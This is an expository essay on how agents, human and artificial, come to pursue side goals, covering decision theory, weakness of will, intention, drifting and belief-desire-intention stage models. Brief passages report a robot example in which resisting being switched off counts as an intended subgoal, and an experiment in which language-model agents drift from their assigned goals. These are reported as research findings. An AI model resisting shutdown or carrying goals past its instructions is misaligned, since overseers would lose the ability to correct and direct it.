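# Why and how agents begin pursuing side goals

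## What is a side goal, and what needs explaining?

A side goal is a goal that an agent pursues alongside, or instead of, the goal it had already committed to. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. People often take up side goals, but they also think of attractive ones, approve of them, and never begin. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how agents evaluate goals and how they carry them out, but none of these fields has an accepted account of how an agent goes from considering a goal to pursuing it.

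A doctoral student has measurements from several instruments that each write dates differently, so she writes a small program to clean the data. She thinks other people must have the same problem, so she puts the program online. A stranger reports a bug, which she fixes, and someone else asks for a new feature. Eight months later she is answering questions about file formats that her own data never contained, and she has made little progress on her thesis since spring. She never decided that maintaining the program was worth delaying her doctorate, and if her supervisor had asked her at the start whether it was, she would probably have said no.

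### Telling a side goal from its neighbours

Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a text for psychology students, defines a goal as "the cognitive representation of a desired state". *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014), which is about robots, defines it more narrowly as a set of states of the world that an agent desires to bring about by its own action. This definition excludes a wish for a sunny day, because nobody can act to achieve it, and improvement in general, because it has no end point. The psychologists Austin and Vancouver, whose definition appears in *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs*, allow for goals that direct a person's pursuits without her noticing. So the student might be wrong even if she sincerely denied that the program had become a goal of hers.

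Her main goal is the thesis, which she had already committed to when the program came along. Getting the program to work was at first a subgoal, pursued only as a means to the thesis. Looking after it for strangers is a side goal. All three can look the same to an observer, since each has her at her desk writing code. The test that separates them is persistence, meaning whether she keeps pursuing the goal, and finds new means to it, once it no longer serves the main goal.

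*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives a formal definition that makes the difference between side goals and subgoals exact. An agent has a persistent goal *p* when it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to come true, and will keep wanting this until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. The definition can also include a condition *q*, which is the agent's reason for keeping the goal. If the agent comes to believe that *q* is false, it can drop *p*. A subgoal is a persistent goal whose *q* is a further goal. For example, the student wants a working program for as long as she wants clean data for the thesis. A side goal is a persistent goal whose *q* no longer mentions the main goal, as when the student, by the eighth month, wants the program for some reason other than the thesis.

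The requirement of new means is meant to exclude side effects. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), a short survey of logics for goals and desires, gives the standard example of a person who has the goal of going to the dentist and knows that it will hurt, but does not have the goal of being in pain. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains the difference in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) with the example of a man who intends to run a marathon and believes that this will wear down his sneakers. He intends to reach the track by nine, so he is disposed to work out how to get there. But he gives no thought to how he might wear down his sneakers, and if they turned out to be indestructible, he would not look for rougher ground to run on. The delay to the student's thesis is also a side effect, because although she can foresee it and may even cause it knowingly, she does nothing to make sure it happens.

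A passing distraction fails the test for a different reason. Suppose the student spends an hour choosing a colour for the program's logo instead of working on her thesis, then the telephone rings and she never thinks of the logo again. The activity ends when her attention moves, and she makes no plan to come back to it.

A similar test doesn't require waiting eight months. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that another action would also produce that outcome would make the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light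 the fire, so its destruction was a side effect. This definition separates goals from side effects, but it counts both subgoals and side goals as intended. In another of the paper's examples, a robot fetches coffee, and the definition counts getting the beans and resisting being switched off as intended, along with getting the coffee. To distinguish a side goal from a subgoal, one has to guarantee the *main* goal and see what the agent still does. If the student were guaranteed clean data and a finished thesis, she would still answer bug reports, so answering them is a side goal.

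Persistence alone is weak evidence of a side goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models acting as agents were told to minimise emissions as an instrumental goal until a threshold was passed, then return at once to maximising profit. Most of the models drifted from whichever goal was active, both before and after the switch. In a 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. A model that keeps cutting emissions after the switch has certainly carried a subgoal past its use, but it is harder to say whether it has acquired a side goal. The researchers designed the experiment to isolate the influence of context built up in the earlier phase, and the drift score does not show whether a model is pursuing a side goal or only continuing a pattern, in which case it might do nothing if its usual way of cutting emissions were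 blocked.

### Four events that ordinary speech runs together

"She got into maintaining software" covers several events. The goal came to mind. She evaluated it, judging how good it would be and what it would require, without yet committing to it. She adopted it, and from then on it shaped her other plans, so she kept Friday mornings clear for it. At some point she initiated it, meaning she took the first action for its sake.

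These can occur without one another, and not always in that order. The student may resolve to write a manual next month and never open the file, which is adoption without initiation. She may have evaluated the maintenance work only after months of doing it. Researchers who build or advise agents have had to make the same distinctions for practical reasons. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for people who coach exercise, warns that a client may desire an outcome but not be committed to it until they are willing to put feeling, thought and behaviour into it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software agent that separates remembering a goal from acting on it. The system checks the past record for evidence that the goal exists, and separately checks the present observation for evidence that now is an opportunity to advance it.

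*Building momentum*, a computational study of persistence, models keeping a goal and acting on it as separate choices. In each round of a card game, the simulated player compares the value of its current goal with that of the best alternative. The larger the current goal's advantage, the more likely the player is to keep it. The player then chooses whether to act on that goal or explore. The same advantage influences this second choice, but a separate parameter sets how strongly. A player can therefore keep a goal consistently but be fairly unreliable about acting on it.

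### Where the puzzle lies

Setting evaluation against pursuit gives four combinations, which the student's case can fill.

| | She pursues it | She does not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| **She judges it worth pursuing** | Putting the program online, at the cost of an afternoon | Writing a short paper about the program, which she is sure would help her career |
| **She does not judge it worth pursuing** | Maintaining the program for strangers | Rewriting the program in a faster language |

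The bottom row includes both goals she has judged and rejected and goals she has never judged. Maintenance probably belongs with the goals she has never judged, because her favourable judgement was only about an afternoon's work, and the larger commitment developed afterwards.

Publishing the program and leaving it in its old language call for no special explanation. An agent commonly adopts a goal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it, "on the basis of an overall practical assessment of his options and opportunities". The usual way to make that precise is expected utility. List the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), multiply by its probability given that option, and add up:

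EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

The agent then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose there is a one in five chance that other people will use the program, and the student values that at 15. Publishing is then worth 3, so if an afternoon on the thesis is worth 2, she should publish. If eight months of maintenance would bring her 20 but lose her 60 worth of progress, she should stop after the one afternoon.

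A goal can be attractive and still come out worse in this comparison. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, define a goal as something the agent prefers to have rather than lack, other things being equal, and point out that other things often are not equal. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without, depending on how long the bananas took to get and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Achieving a goal therefore need not raise expected utility. The rows of the table concern whether the goal is worth its cost overall, and the student can find maintenance appealing without ever concluding that it is.

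That leaves the unwritten paper and the maintenance. Under expected utility, the choice follows from the ranking, with no further step that could block a high-ranked goal or let a low-ranked one through. A defender can reply that we got the student's utilities wrong, because she dreads writing the paper and enjoys being thanked more than she admits. Sometimes this will be right. But if we infer her utilities from whatever she ends up doing, both puzzling cells become empty by definition, and the theory no longer explains why she did one thing and not the other. Wellman and Doyle observe that adopting a goal expresses some commitment to pursuing it as well as its desirability, but they analyze only desirability.

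People often judge a goal worthwhile but don't pursue it. A University of Waterloo news item on work by the philosopher Paul Thagard and his colleagues, *Why do good intentions often fail?*, calls this the "intention-action gap". Strictly, the term applies only to people who already intend to act. The student's paper could have stalled at that stage, or earlier, if she approved of the idea but never made it a plan. Pursuing a goal without first judging it favourably is odder, because evaluation seems to have been skipped or overruled.

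### Two ways of valuing an action

Part of the oddness may come from treating evaluation as one process. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from reward, distinguish two. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes both. A *model-based* agent has learned how its actions change the world and which situations bring reward, and it uses that knowledge to plan when it makes a choice. A *model-free* agent stores an estimate for each action, called a cached value, based on the reward that followed the action in the past. It chooses by looking up these values, which takes almost no computation, but a value changes only when the agent takes the action again and experiences what follows.

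Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adams that shows the difference in rats. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When he returned the lever, rats with moderate training left it alone, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. These rats relied on the lever's cached value, which had not dropped because pressing it had never led to illness, even though they had since learned to associate the food with illness. People show a similar pattern. Gershman and colleagues cite studies of virtual mazes in which most participants, after nine runs, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. They add that relying on habit can be rational, since the effort it saves is often worth the occasional mistake.

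The student has been thanked dozens of times after opening the bug reports, while a thesis chapter brings nothing for weeks. Her cached values may therefore favour the bug reports, even though she would rank the chapter higher if she planned ahead. She would then have two conflicting evaluations, and the table records only the one she reaches by planning ahead. This is a promising explanation of why the bug reports attract her, but it explains the rest of her behaviour less well. Unlike the overtrained rat, which repeats one familiar action, the student would find another site and move everything across if the one hosting her program shut down. A stored value for a familiar action would not produce that behaviour on its own.

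Neither kind of valuing explains how an agent comes to have one goal rather than another. Agents in standard reinforcement learning pursue goals that are given to them, but Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that alternates between selecting a goal and pursuing it. Planning requires less computation once the goal is fixed, because the agent has fewer possibilities to search, but the agent may then persevere with a poor goal, as people are known to do. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, ask how an agent's values could select its goals without circularity if its goals determine what it values. This is less of a problem for a side goal, since the student already wants things and can judge a new goal by them. But if she judged the maintenance by her thesis, she would reject it, so something else must support it.

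Rolf and Asada complained in 2014 that robotics, neuroscience and psychology all lacked a general explanation of how an agent that starts with no goals might acquire them. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) sketches an artificial individual with lasting moods and a personality, but still leaves to future research how internal evaluations give rise to goals and continue to influence behaviour.

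Inconsistent vocabulary makes the research harder to combine. *What's the Goal?*, a paper on goals and mental illness, finds no consensus definition of a goal even among researchers who model them computationally. Some mean a desired state, others a reward function or something close to a habit. Reinforcement learning researchers call the step from evaluation to pursuit "goal selection", while psychologists call it "goal commitment". Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, say that a system "adopts" its goals when it shapes its behaviour because of them, rather than merely interpreting itself as having them. "Intention" is the most confusing of these terms. In the exercise statement, an intention falls short of commitment, but for Bratman, much of what an intention does is commit the agent. On the view Bratman was arguing against, an intention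 is nothing more than certain desires and beliefs, so there is no separate step to name.

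## Is judging a goal worthwhile enough to make an agent pursue it?

According to one long-standing view, judging a goal more worthwhile than the alternatives is enough to make an agent pursue it, at least if the agent is free and able to act. The agent does what it ranks highest, with no further step needed between ranking the options and choosing one. This would mean that the student who keeps maintaining her program for strangers prefers to maintain it. It would also mean that the student who approves of writing a short paper but never writes it doesn't really prefer to write it.

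### The view that there is no gap

Decision theory alone doesn't imply that an agent will pursue a goal it judges worthwhile. Mullen (2018), in a philosophy thesis, describes it as a theory of what an agent *ought* to choose, which is the best option given the agent's beliefs and desires. Applying it to what agents actually do takes a further assumption, and social scientists often assume that people are rational enough for the theory to explain their behaviour. In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit writes that such an explanation ideally shows that an action was the best way to satisfy the agent's desires, given beliefs that rest on the optimal amount of evidence. The theory of revealed preference connects preference to action by definition. It defines preferring one option to another as choosing it when both are available, so if an agent could have pursued a goal and didn't,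 it never preferred that goal.

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of words like "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reconstructs his argument. The function of a judgement such as "I ought to write the paper" is to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command to oneself, such as "Let me write the paper", rather than a description of the world. Anyone who accepts a judgement must accept what it entails, so a student who thinks she ought to write the paper also accepts the command to write it. For Hare, sincerely accepting a command to oneself involves carrying it out, if the time to act is now and one is physically and psychologically able. On this view, if the student could write the paper now and doesn't, she never truly judged that she ought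 to.

Hare explained apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people, like Medea, are helpless against their passions. Others use "ought" in inverted commas, meaning only that most people would say they ought to. Both happen, but J. L. Austin described a diner who fits neither explanation. The dessert at a college dinner is divided into one segment per person, and he takes two without snatching or losing control.

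The view still has some support. Hare argued that if judging an action best had no special connection with doing it, ignoring the best action would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another. People do find it odd when someone judges an action best and ignores it. They also decide what to do by deliberating about what would be best, which would be strange if the answer had no bearing on their choices. So there is some connection between judging an action best and doing it, and the dispute is over whether it is strong enough to guarantee action.

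The unwritten paper is a hard case for Hare because of his proviso that now must be the occasion for acting. If a paper would be worth writing at some point this year, the student's failure to write it at any particular hour doesn't show that they were insincere in judging it worthwhile.

Expected utility theory can explain this better than Hare can. Suppose the paper is worth 30 to the student whenever she finishes it. Starting it means one unpleasant day, for which she subtracts 10 if the day is today but only 8 if it is tomorrow. Starting today is then worth 20 and starting tomorrow 22, so she waits. The next morning she faces the same comparison and waits again. She always takes the option she ranks highest, and she ranks writing the paper far above never writing it, yet she never writes it. This is probably the best defence of the no-gap view, since it doesn't require her to be insincere.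 But it gives up the claim that judging a goal worthwhile is enough to make an agent pursue it, because each morning she ranks the actions open to her that day, and her favourable judgement of the goal doesn't guarantee that any action towards it will rank highest.

Revealed preference handles this case less well, because an observer can infer from the missing paper that she preferred other things only if writing it was among the options she compared. If it never crossed her mind at her desk, her behaviour isn't evidence of how she ranks it.

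### What a ranking leaves out

Expected utility ranks a list of options that it takes as given. Mullen proposes that your options are typically the decisions you are certain you can make. The student can be certain that she can decide to write the paper, but not that she can finish it. On this proposal, even following decision theory flawlessly would only lead her to decide to write the paper.

Evaluation also has to stop at some point, and the formula doesn't specify when. Ullmann-Margalit's ideal explanation mentions the optimal amount of evidence, but working out that amount requires evidence too. Real agents stop somewhere, sometimes without a result. Rozeboom (2015) points out in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that something may interrupt deliberation, or the agent may suspend it, before it produces a decision. The student, for example, may have thought about the paper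 on a dozen train journeys, each of which ended before they had decided anything.

Something then has to act on the ranking. A route planner on a phone can compute the fastest way to the station, but it can't take anyone there. If the same computation is connected to a car's controls, the car drives there. The ranking of routes is identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A defender of the no-gap view can fairly reply that an agent, by definition, is something in which the ranking is connected to action. But this reply assumes the connection works, and doesn't explain why it works for some goals and fails for others.

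Finally, pursuing a goal can change the values that went into the ranking. Ullmann-Margalit thinks decision theory works for middle-sized decisions but fails for very small ones and for very large ones, which transform a person's beliefs and desires. *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. His new values favoured a choice that his old ones counted against, and no ranking made beforehand could use both sets without some rule for weighing them against each other. Similarly, by the eighth month the student may value being a maintainer in a way that she didn't when she put the program online.

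### Acting against one's better judgement

Suppose that at ten at night the student answers a bug report while thinking that, all things considered, it would be better to finish her chapter. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. In a paper of 1970 that set the terms of the modern debate, Donald Davidson defined it by three conditions: the agent does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a*. He was certain that such actions occur. But he also found two principles plausible that seem to rule them out:

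- P1. Suppose an agent wants to do *a* more than *b* and thinks she is free to do either. If she intentionally does one of them, it will be *a*.
- P2. An agent who judges *a* better than *b* also wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together they imply that if the student judges the chapter better, she will not answer the bug report instead. Davidson kept both principles and re-examined the judgement. Practical reasoning starts from judgements about particular considerations. The student judges that the chapter is better in light of her deadline, and that the bug report is better in light of a stranger's lost data. Neither judgement commits her to a conclusion, or she would be committed to both. She can then put all the considerations together and judge that the chapter is better *in light of everything she has considered*. Davidson pointed out that this judgement has the same form as the earlier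 ones, since it still relates an option to a body of reasons. It therefore differs from the all-out judgement that the chapter is better, which is not relative to any reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a detective. Hercule Poirot may observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. The weak-willed agent also stops short of a conclusion. She doesn't contradict herself, but she violates Davidson's principle of continence, which requires her to act on the judgement based on all her reasons. P1 and P2 still hold, because they concern the all-out judgement, which she never reaches.

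If Davidson is right, an all-out judgement in favour of a goal is enough for pursuit, but judging that the reasons favour it is not. Michael Bratman argued that even this concedes too much to the no-gap view. He imagined Sam, who is depressed, well into a bottle of wine, and has to get up early the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Poirot is holding back a conclusion, but nothing suggests that Sam is. He drinks despite having concluded that it would be best to abstain.

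The strongest reply is that weakness of will is only a change of preference. Sam thought this afternoon that he should abstain, and with the wine in front of him he thinks otherwise. A good deal of apparent weakness probably is like this. Richard Holton, in the annotated *Bibliography* of his own work, says that temptation typically shifts people's judgement about what is best. But Sam still says, while drinking, that he should abstain. The claim that he is wrong about his own mind needs some evidence besides the drinking, or the reply again infers preference from behaviour alone, as revealed preference does. The reply also has an odd consequence for the student, who has approved of her paper for a year. Her preference would have to reverse whenever she sits down to work and reverse back by the evening. That could be true, and somebody could check it by asking her at her desk.

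Other philosophers weaken the connection that P2 asserts. Alfred Mele holds that the motivational force of a want can fail to match the agent's evaluation of its object, for instance when a reward is close. Michael Stocker holds that mood, energy and interest can also separate motivation from evaluation. These views make Sam easy to understand, but critics ask in what sense he drinks freely if he is moved by a force out of proportion to anything he values. His case then starts to look like Medea's. A theory of side goals faces the same objection, because the student does not seem to be compelled when she opens the bug reports.

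When an agent acts against its judgement, the judgement may be wrong. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to pursue a doctorate in chemistry. She is poorly suited to the career and increasingly restless and sad, but she discounts these feelings when she reconsiders the question. If she quits on impulse, against her judgement, she does what she has most reason to do. Traditionalists answer that her *reasoning* was still defective, since she ignored its conclusion, and both points can be true. The student's hours on the program may likewise reflect something true about her that her official ranking omits.

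Holton thinks philosophers have misidentified weakness of will, which he defines as giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention formed in order to withstand later inclinations. Stroud and Svirsky (2019) note in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that he later became less sure that ordinary speakers use the phrase this way. His distinction is useful whatever the phrase means. If the student resolves to ignore bug reports until the chapter is done and gives in after two days, she has broken a resolution, whereas she never made one about the paper.

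### The tortoise who agrees with everything

Another argument against the no-gap view comes from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. As Epoché Magazine's *What's Wrong with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise* describes it, the Tortoise asks Achilles why someone who grants that every A is a B, and that a particular thing is an A, must also grant that the thing is a B. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts it and asks why he must now accept the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, and the Tortoise can ask the same question each time.

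Simon Blackburn, in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995), turned the puzzle from belief to action. Imagine the student as the tortoise. She agrees that writing the paper is the best thing she could do this month, and sits still. Her supervisor gets her to agree that one ought to do what is best. She agrees too that, given all this, she ought to start now. She is still sitting there. The argument runs:

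1. An agent can accept a judgement about what is best and do nothing.
2. An agent can also accept any further judgement, including the judgement that she ought to act on the earlier ones, and do nothing.
3. So no collection of judgements, however large, amounts to acting, and whatever gets the agent to act is something other than one more judgement.

Blackburn concluded, in the tradition of David Hume, that deliberation can move the will only with something that fact and reason do not supply. Others draw a lesson about reasoning itself. *Constructivism and particularism* says that recognizing a form of inference as valid is different from reasoning with it. The chapter credits Christine Korsgaard with a practical version of this point, which uses an analogy with maps to distinguish knowledge from action.

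Hare would reject the first premise, since on his view a tortoise who sits still hasn't sincerely agreed. A less question-begging reply accepts the argument but limits what it shows. Most people who believe the premises in Carroll's puzzle simply draw the conclusion, because they have a standing disposition to do so. The puzzle therefore doesn't prove that people need something more than belief in the premises each time they draw a conclusion. An agent could have a similar disposition to do whatever it judges best, and then its judgement would be enough to make it act. This reply probably succeeds against the claim that every action needs a special act of will, but it doesn't explain the disposition, including why the student's disposition responds to bug reports and not to the paper. The argument also counts against the intuitive remedy of giving her another reason to think the paper is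 worth writing, which may do nothing if she already agrees that it is.

### When the options tie

Sometimes an agent evaluates its options properly and still has no reason to pick one over another. Ulatowski, in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, states the problem in three suppositions: the agent can take only one of two options, prefers neither to the other, and prefers having one of them to having none. The ass stands between two equally good piles of hay, and it would starve if it acted only when one option ranked above the rest. People in this position do take one of the options, so something other than the ranking must settle which one.

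Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser called selecting without a preference *picking*, and distinguished it from *choosing*, which requires one. Leibniz had already accepted that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". According to *The Concept of Picking*, when an agent's reasons don't decide between the options, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons.

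Richard Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, explains why she and Morgenbesser thought exact ties were common. A shopper faces a tie between two cans of soup if she knows of no difference between them, or if the differences she knows of don't affect their value to her. Shoppers often deal with this by adopting a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can. An observer who relied on revealed preference would conclude that such a shopper prefers left-hand cans, even though she adopted the rule because she didn't care which can she got.

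The no-gap theorist can explain ties well without positing a will. The agent takes any option that no other option beats, using a tie-breaker such as a coin flip or the order of the list. But the tie-breaker is then part of the explanation. If the student has a free morning and thinks neither writing a manual nor adding a feature is better, the one she starts may depend on which file happened to be open, and even a complete record of her values would not be enough to predict it.

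### Intention as a separate state

Davidson's early theory did not include a separate state of intending. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that mentioning the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief. Bratman rejects this because people make plans. They decide in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between options that their desires and beliefs leave equally attractive, and then use the plan to coordinate what they do later. An intention is typically an element of such a plan.

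His main evidence that intentions differ from desires is that intentions have to be consistent with each other. He can rationally desire to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Intentions have to be jointly achievable given what the agent believes, because otherwise they couldn't coordinate anything.

Those who want to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs can try to explain this too. Perhaps intending to play is wanting to play and believing that one will. Someone who knows that he can't both play and finish the paper can't consistently believe that he will do both, so the conflict between the intentions is just a conflict between beliefs. This explanation works for confident agents, but it works less well for someone who intends to finish a paper today and doubts that he will, because he lacks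 the belief it requires.

Bratman also argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. He tries for both to improve his chances, and hits the first through skill, so he hits it intentionally. But if he intends to hit it, then by symmetry he also intends to hit the second, and he has two intentions that he knows are incompatible. That would be irrational, and his strategy is sensible, so he can't have both intentions. He must intend *something*, but it need not be hitting that target. Similarly, the student could have intentionally answered every bug report for months without ever intending to maintain the program.

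A separate state of intention explains why agents stick to what they have settled on, but not what makes them settle on it. Bratman's later work, including computer tests, examines how existing plans constrain deliberation by filtering new options, so it too concerns what happens once an intention exists.

Rozeboom argues that people who are deliberating hold back from each option because they are not yet willing to accept its downsides, and that a decision settles the matter by making them willing. He describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as merely a prediction. Rozeboom thinks this father is not fully settled, because expecting a downside is different from being willing to accept it. Like the father, the student can foresee that the program will delay her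 thesis, but she keeps working on it without ever having decided to accept the delay.

### Choice as an act

Holton argues that the missing step is choice. *The Act of Choice* (2006) describes choice as an action that the agent's prior beliefs and desires do not determine. Someone who is wondering what to do normally won't act until they choose, and choosing is normally enough to get them to act. People need to choose because they often can't work out what is best. Choosing differs from picking at random because people often draw on abilities that help them choose well, even when they couldn't have defended the choice beforehand. They then often judge an option best after choosing it, which reverses the order that the no-gap view requires.

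Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on the act of choice address several objections. One is that some subjective ranking must determine the agent's action, but the notes reply that the agent has no such ranking. Another is that agents satisfice, meaning that they act on the belief that an option is good enough. But several options may be good enough at once, so that belief only makes an option eligible. A third is that if choosing is an act, it seems that one must choose to choose, and so on without end. The notes reply that not every act involves a choice, since automatic acts don't, and that people don't normally choose to perform their acts of choosing.

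Vierkant (2017), in *Choice in a two systems world*, raises the worry that if choosing is just weighing reasons, there is no room for a further act. Holton's answer depends on cases where weighing gives no result, so it is least convincing where the student already has a clear view, as she does about the paper. If beliefs and desires don't determine the choice, presumably something else does, or it happens by chance. Holton thinks choice is compatible with determinism, so he can't object to the demand for a cause, but calling the act a choice doesn't identify its cause.

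*Receptivity and the Will* (2009), another philosophical account, analyzes judgement, choice and intention as aspects of a single act at a single time, instead of assuming that judgement and action must be separate steps in a process. This may accurately describe someone who decides to get up and immediately does so. It is harder to apply to someone who judged a goal worthwhile a year ago and still hasn't acted on it, because that person seems to have made the judgement without the choice or intention.

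Holton's third feature also applies only if the question of what to do has arisen. That question has come up repeatedly with the unwritten paper, but it may never have come up with the maintenance as a whole, in which case there is nothing for an act of choice to settle.

### Drifting into a large commitment

Another possibility is what Ullmann-Margalit calls *drifting*. A person drifts when she makes a big decision through a series of steps that she knows are decisions but doesn't realize are big. Only in retrospect can she see that the series determined the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that increasing commitment can lock people into a career or a marriage without their "ever having made a definite decision about it". Janis and Mann also reported a study which found that lawbreakers often arrive at their careers this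 way.

The student's case shows how this can happen. She spent an hour a day on maintenance for 240 days, with a total gain of 20 and a total loss of 60, or about 0.08 gained and 0.25 lost each day. She can see the gain because it arrives as a thank-you message, but she can't see the difference a single hour makes to a thesis that takes years. If she counts the loss as zero, each hour of maintenance looks worthwhile, and she never adds up the total.

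The no-gap theorist can accept all of this. Each time the student answered, she judged that answering was worth an hour. She was wrong about how much time it would take, but her judgement was enough for her to act on, and she only ever considered an hour of work at a time, so we shouldn't expect her to have judged all eight months. This is a good reply, and it means that drifting alone doesn't show that action can diverge from judgement. It shows only that an agent can carry on a large pursuit without ever evaluating it as a whole. But a series of separate favours would end when the occasions for them ended. At some point the student became willing to move the whole program to another site to keep it going, and the favours alone don't explain that change.

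Small steps can also be a sensible policy. Ullmann-Margalit recommends cutting a daunting decision into reversible parts, such as teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes this strategy as testing the waters. An observer could not easily tell it from drifting, because the difference is whether the person knows what the steps might lead to. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that drifters sometimes deceive themselves about this by ignoring signs that they are making a first commitment.

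### What a mechanism would have to supply

If judging a goal worthwhile doesn't guarantee pursuit, a further judgement won't guarantee it either, because the tortoise could accept that one too and still not act. Some other mechanism has to select which goals the agent acts on, even when the evaluation is unfinished or tied. It has to explain both why agents pursue some goals and why other goals stall despite being approved. A shortage of energy might explain the stalling, but it wouldn't explain the maintenance. Attraction alone wouldn't explain why a paper the student finds attractive stays unwritten.

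Answering one bug report is not yet a side goal, so we need to explain why the student continues as well as why she starts. The same mechanism might cause both, or one process might lead her to answer the first stranger and another might turn the answering into a commitment.

We must also be able to detect the mechanism independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose a psychologist says that the student answers bug reports because her tendency to do so is stronger than her tendency to write. If the only measure of a tendency's strength is what she does, the explanation is circular in the same way as one based on revealed preference. The claim becomes informative once the psychologist can estimate the strength beforehand, from the student's past rewards or how long it has been since she last answered a report, and use it to predict what she will do next.

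## What steps do agent theories place between a desire and an action?

Anyone who builds an artificial agent has to specify how its goals lead to behaviour. Much of this work uses the belief-desire-intention framework (BDI), in which an agent keeps separate records of what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. Standard BDI theories follow Bratman in treating intention as a basic state. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri tried to explain where intentions come from by dividing the change from a desire to an intention into stages.

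### Four stages, each controlled by beliefs

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) presented the model in a set of slides, *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*. They made the strong assumption that an agent with a mind cannot activate, prefer, plan for or pursue any goal unless its beliefs support that goal, explicitly or implicitly. In the model, a goal passes through four stages on its way to action.

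| Stage | Beliefs that matter | What the goal becomes if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something has happened that the agent associates with the goal, or that meets a condition built into the goal | Active (a desire) |
| Evaluation | The goal has already come true, will come true by itself, or is impossible | Pursuable |
| Deliberation | The goal costs too much, or conflicts with a goal the agent prefers | Chosen |
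| Checking | The agent lacks the skill, or the conditions for acting are missing | Executive |

The beliefs in the first row activate the goal, and those in the other three rows block it. "Evaluation" here does not include considering value and cost, which the agent does only at the deliberation stage.

A goal is *pursuable* if it is active and the agent has none of the second-row beliefs about it. A pursuable goal is *chosen* if the agent does not believe its costs are high enough to rule it out and does not prefer another goal that it believes conflicts with it. A chosen goal is *executive* if the agent does not believe that any precondition is missing. Two goals can conflict because they cannot both come true, because they compete for the same resources, or because they are alternative means to the same end. The agent's preference between them depends on how valuable it believes each goal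 is and how soon it believes each will expire.

A chosen goal is still not an intention. Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that an intention always combines an outcome with an action meant to produce it:

- The agent intends *p* for the future if *p* is a chosen goal, doing *A* is a chosen goal, and the agent believes that *A* is a means to *p*.
- The agent intends *p* now if the same holds and doing *A* is an executive goal.

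Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, illustrates the first kind with a plan to spend Easter in Capri. In February he is doing nothing about it, but the trip is in his agenda and already limits what else he can plan.

### The student's program, stage by stage

Suppose a stranger writes to the student that her program has garbled his data. She now wants the program to work for people like him, so the goal is active. She doesn't believe that someone else will maintain the program or that maintaining it is impossible, so the goal is pursuable. But she believes that maintaining it would take up the Fridays she needs for her thesis. The two goals compete for the same time, and she prefers the thesis, so the goal of maintaining the program doesn't get past deliberation.

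Then her supervisor tells her that she can't begin the next chapter until new measurements arrive in six weeks. She stops believing that she needs her Fridays for the thesis, so the conflict disappears. This one change of belief is enough to make maintenance a chosen goal, although she values the program and the thesis exactly as before. She knows how to fix the bug and has the code in front of her, so the goal also passes checking, and she starts work.

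Expected utility theory would have predicted the same thing, because using a Friday now means giving up less. The two theories differ when a belief is missing. The expected utility formula requires an estimate of the time and effort that eight months of maintenance would take. Under the stage model, the student only has to lack the belief that it would take too much, as she would if she had never thought about the eight months at all. A goal passes by default unless one of the agent's beliefs blocks it. This is probably the model's most useful idea for understanding side goals, because it means an agent can, without any failure of self-control, pursue a goal that it never judged to be worth the time and effort.

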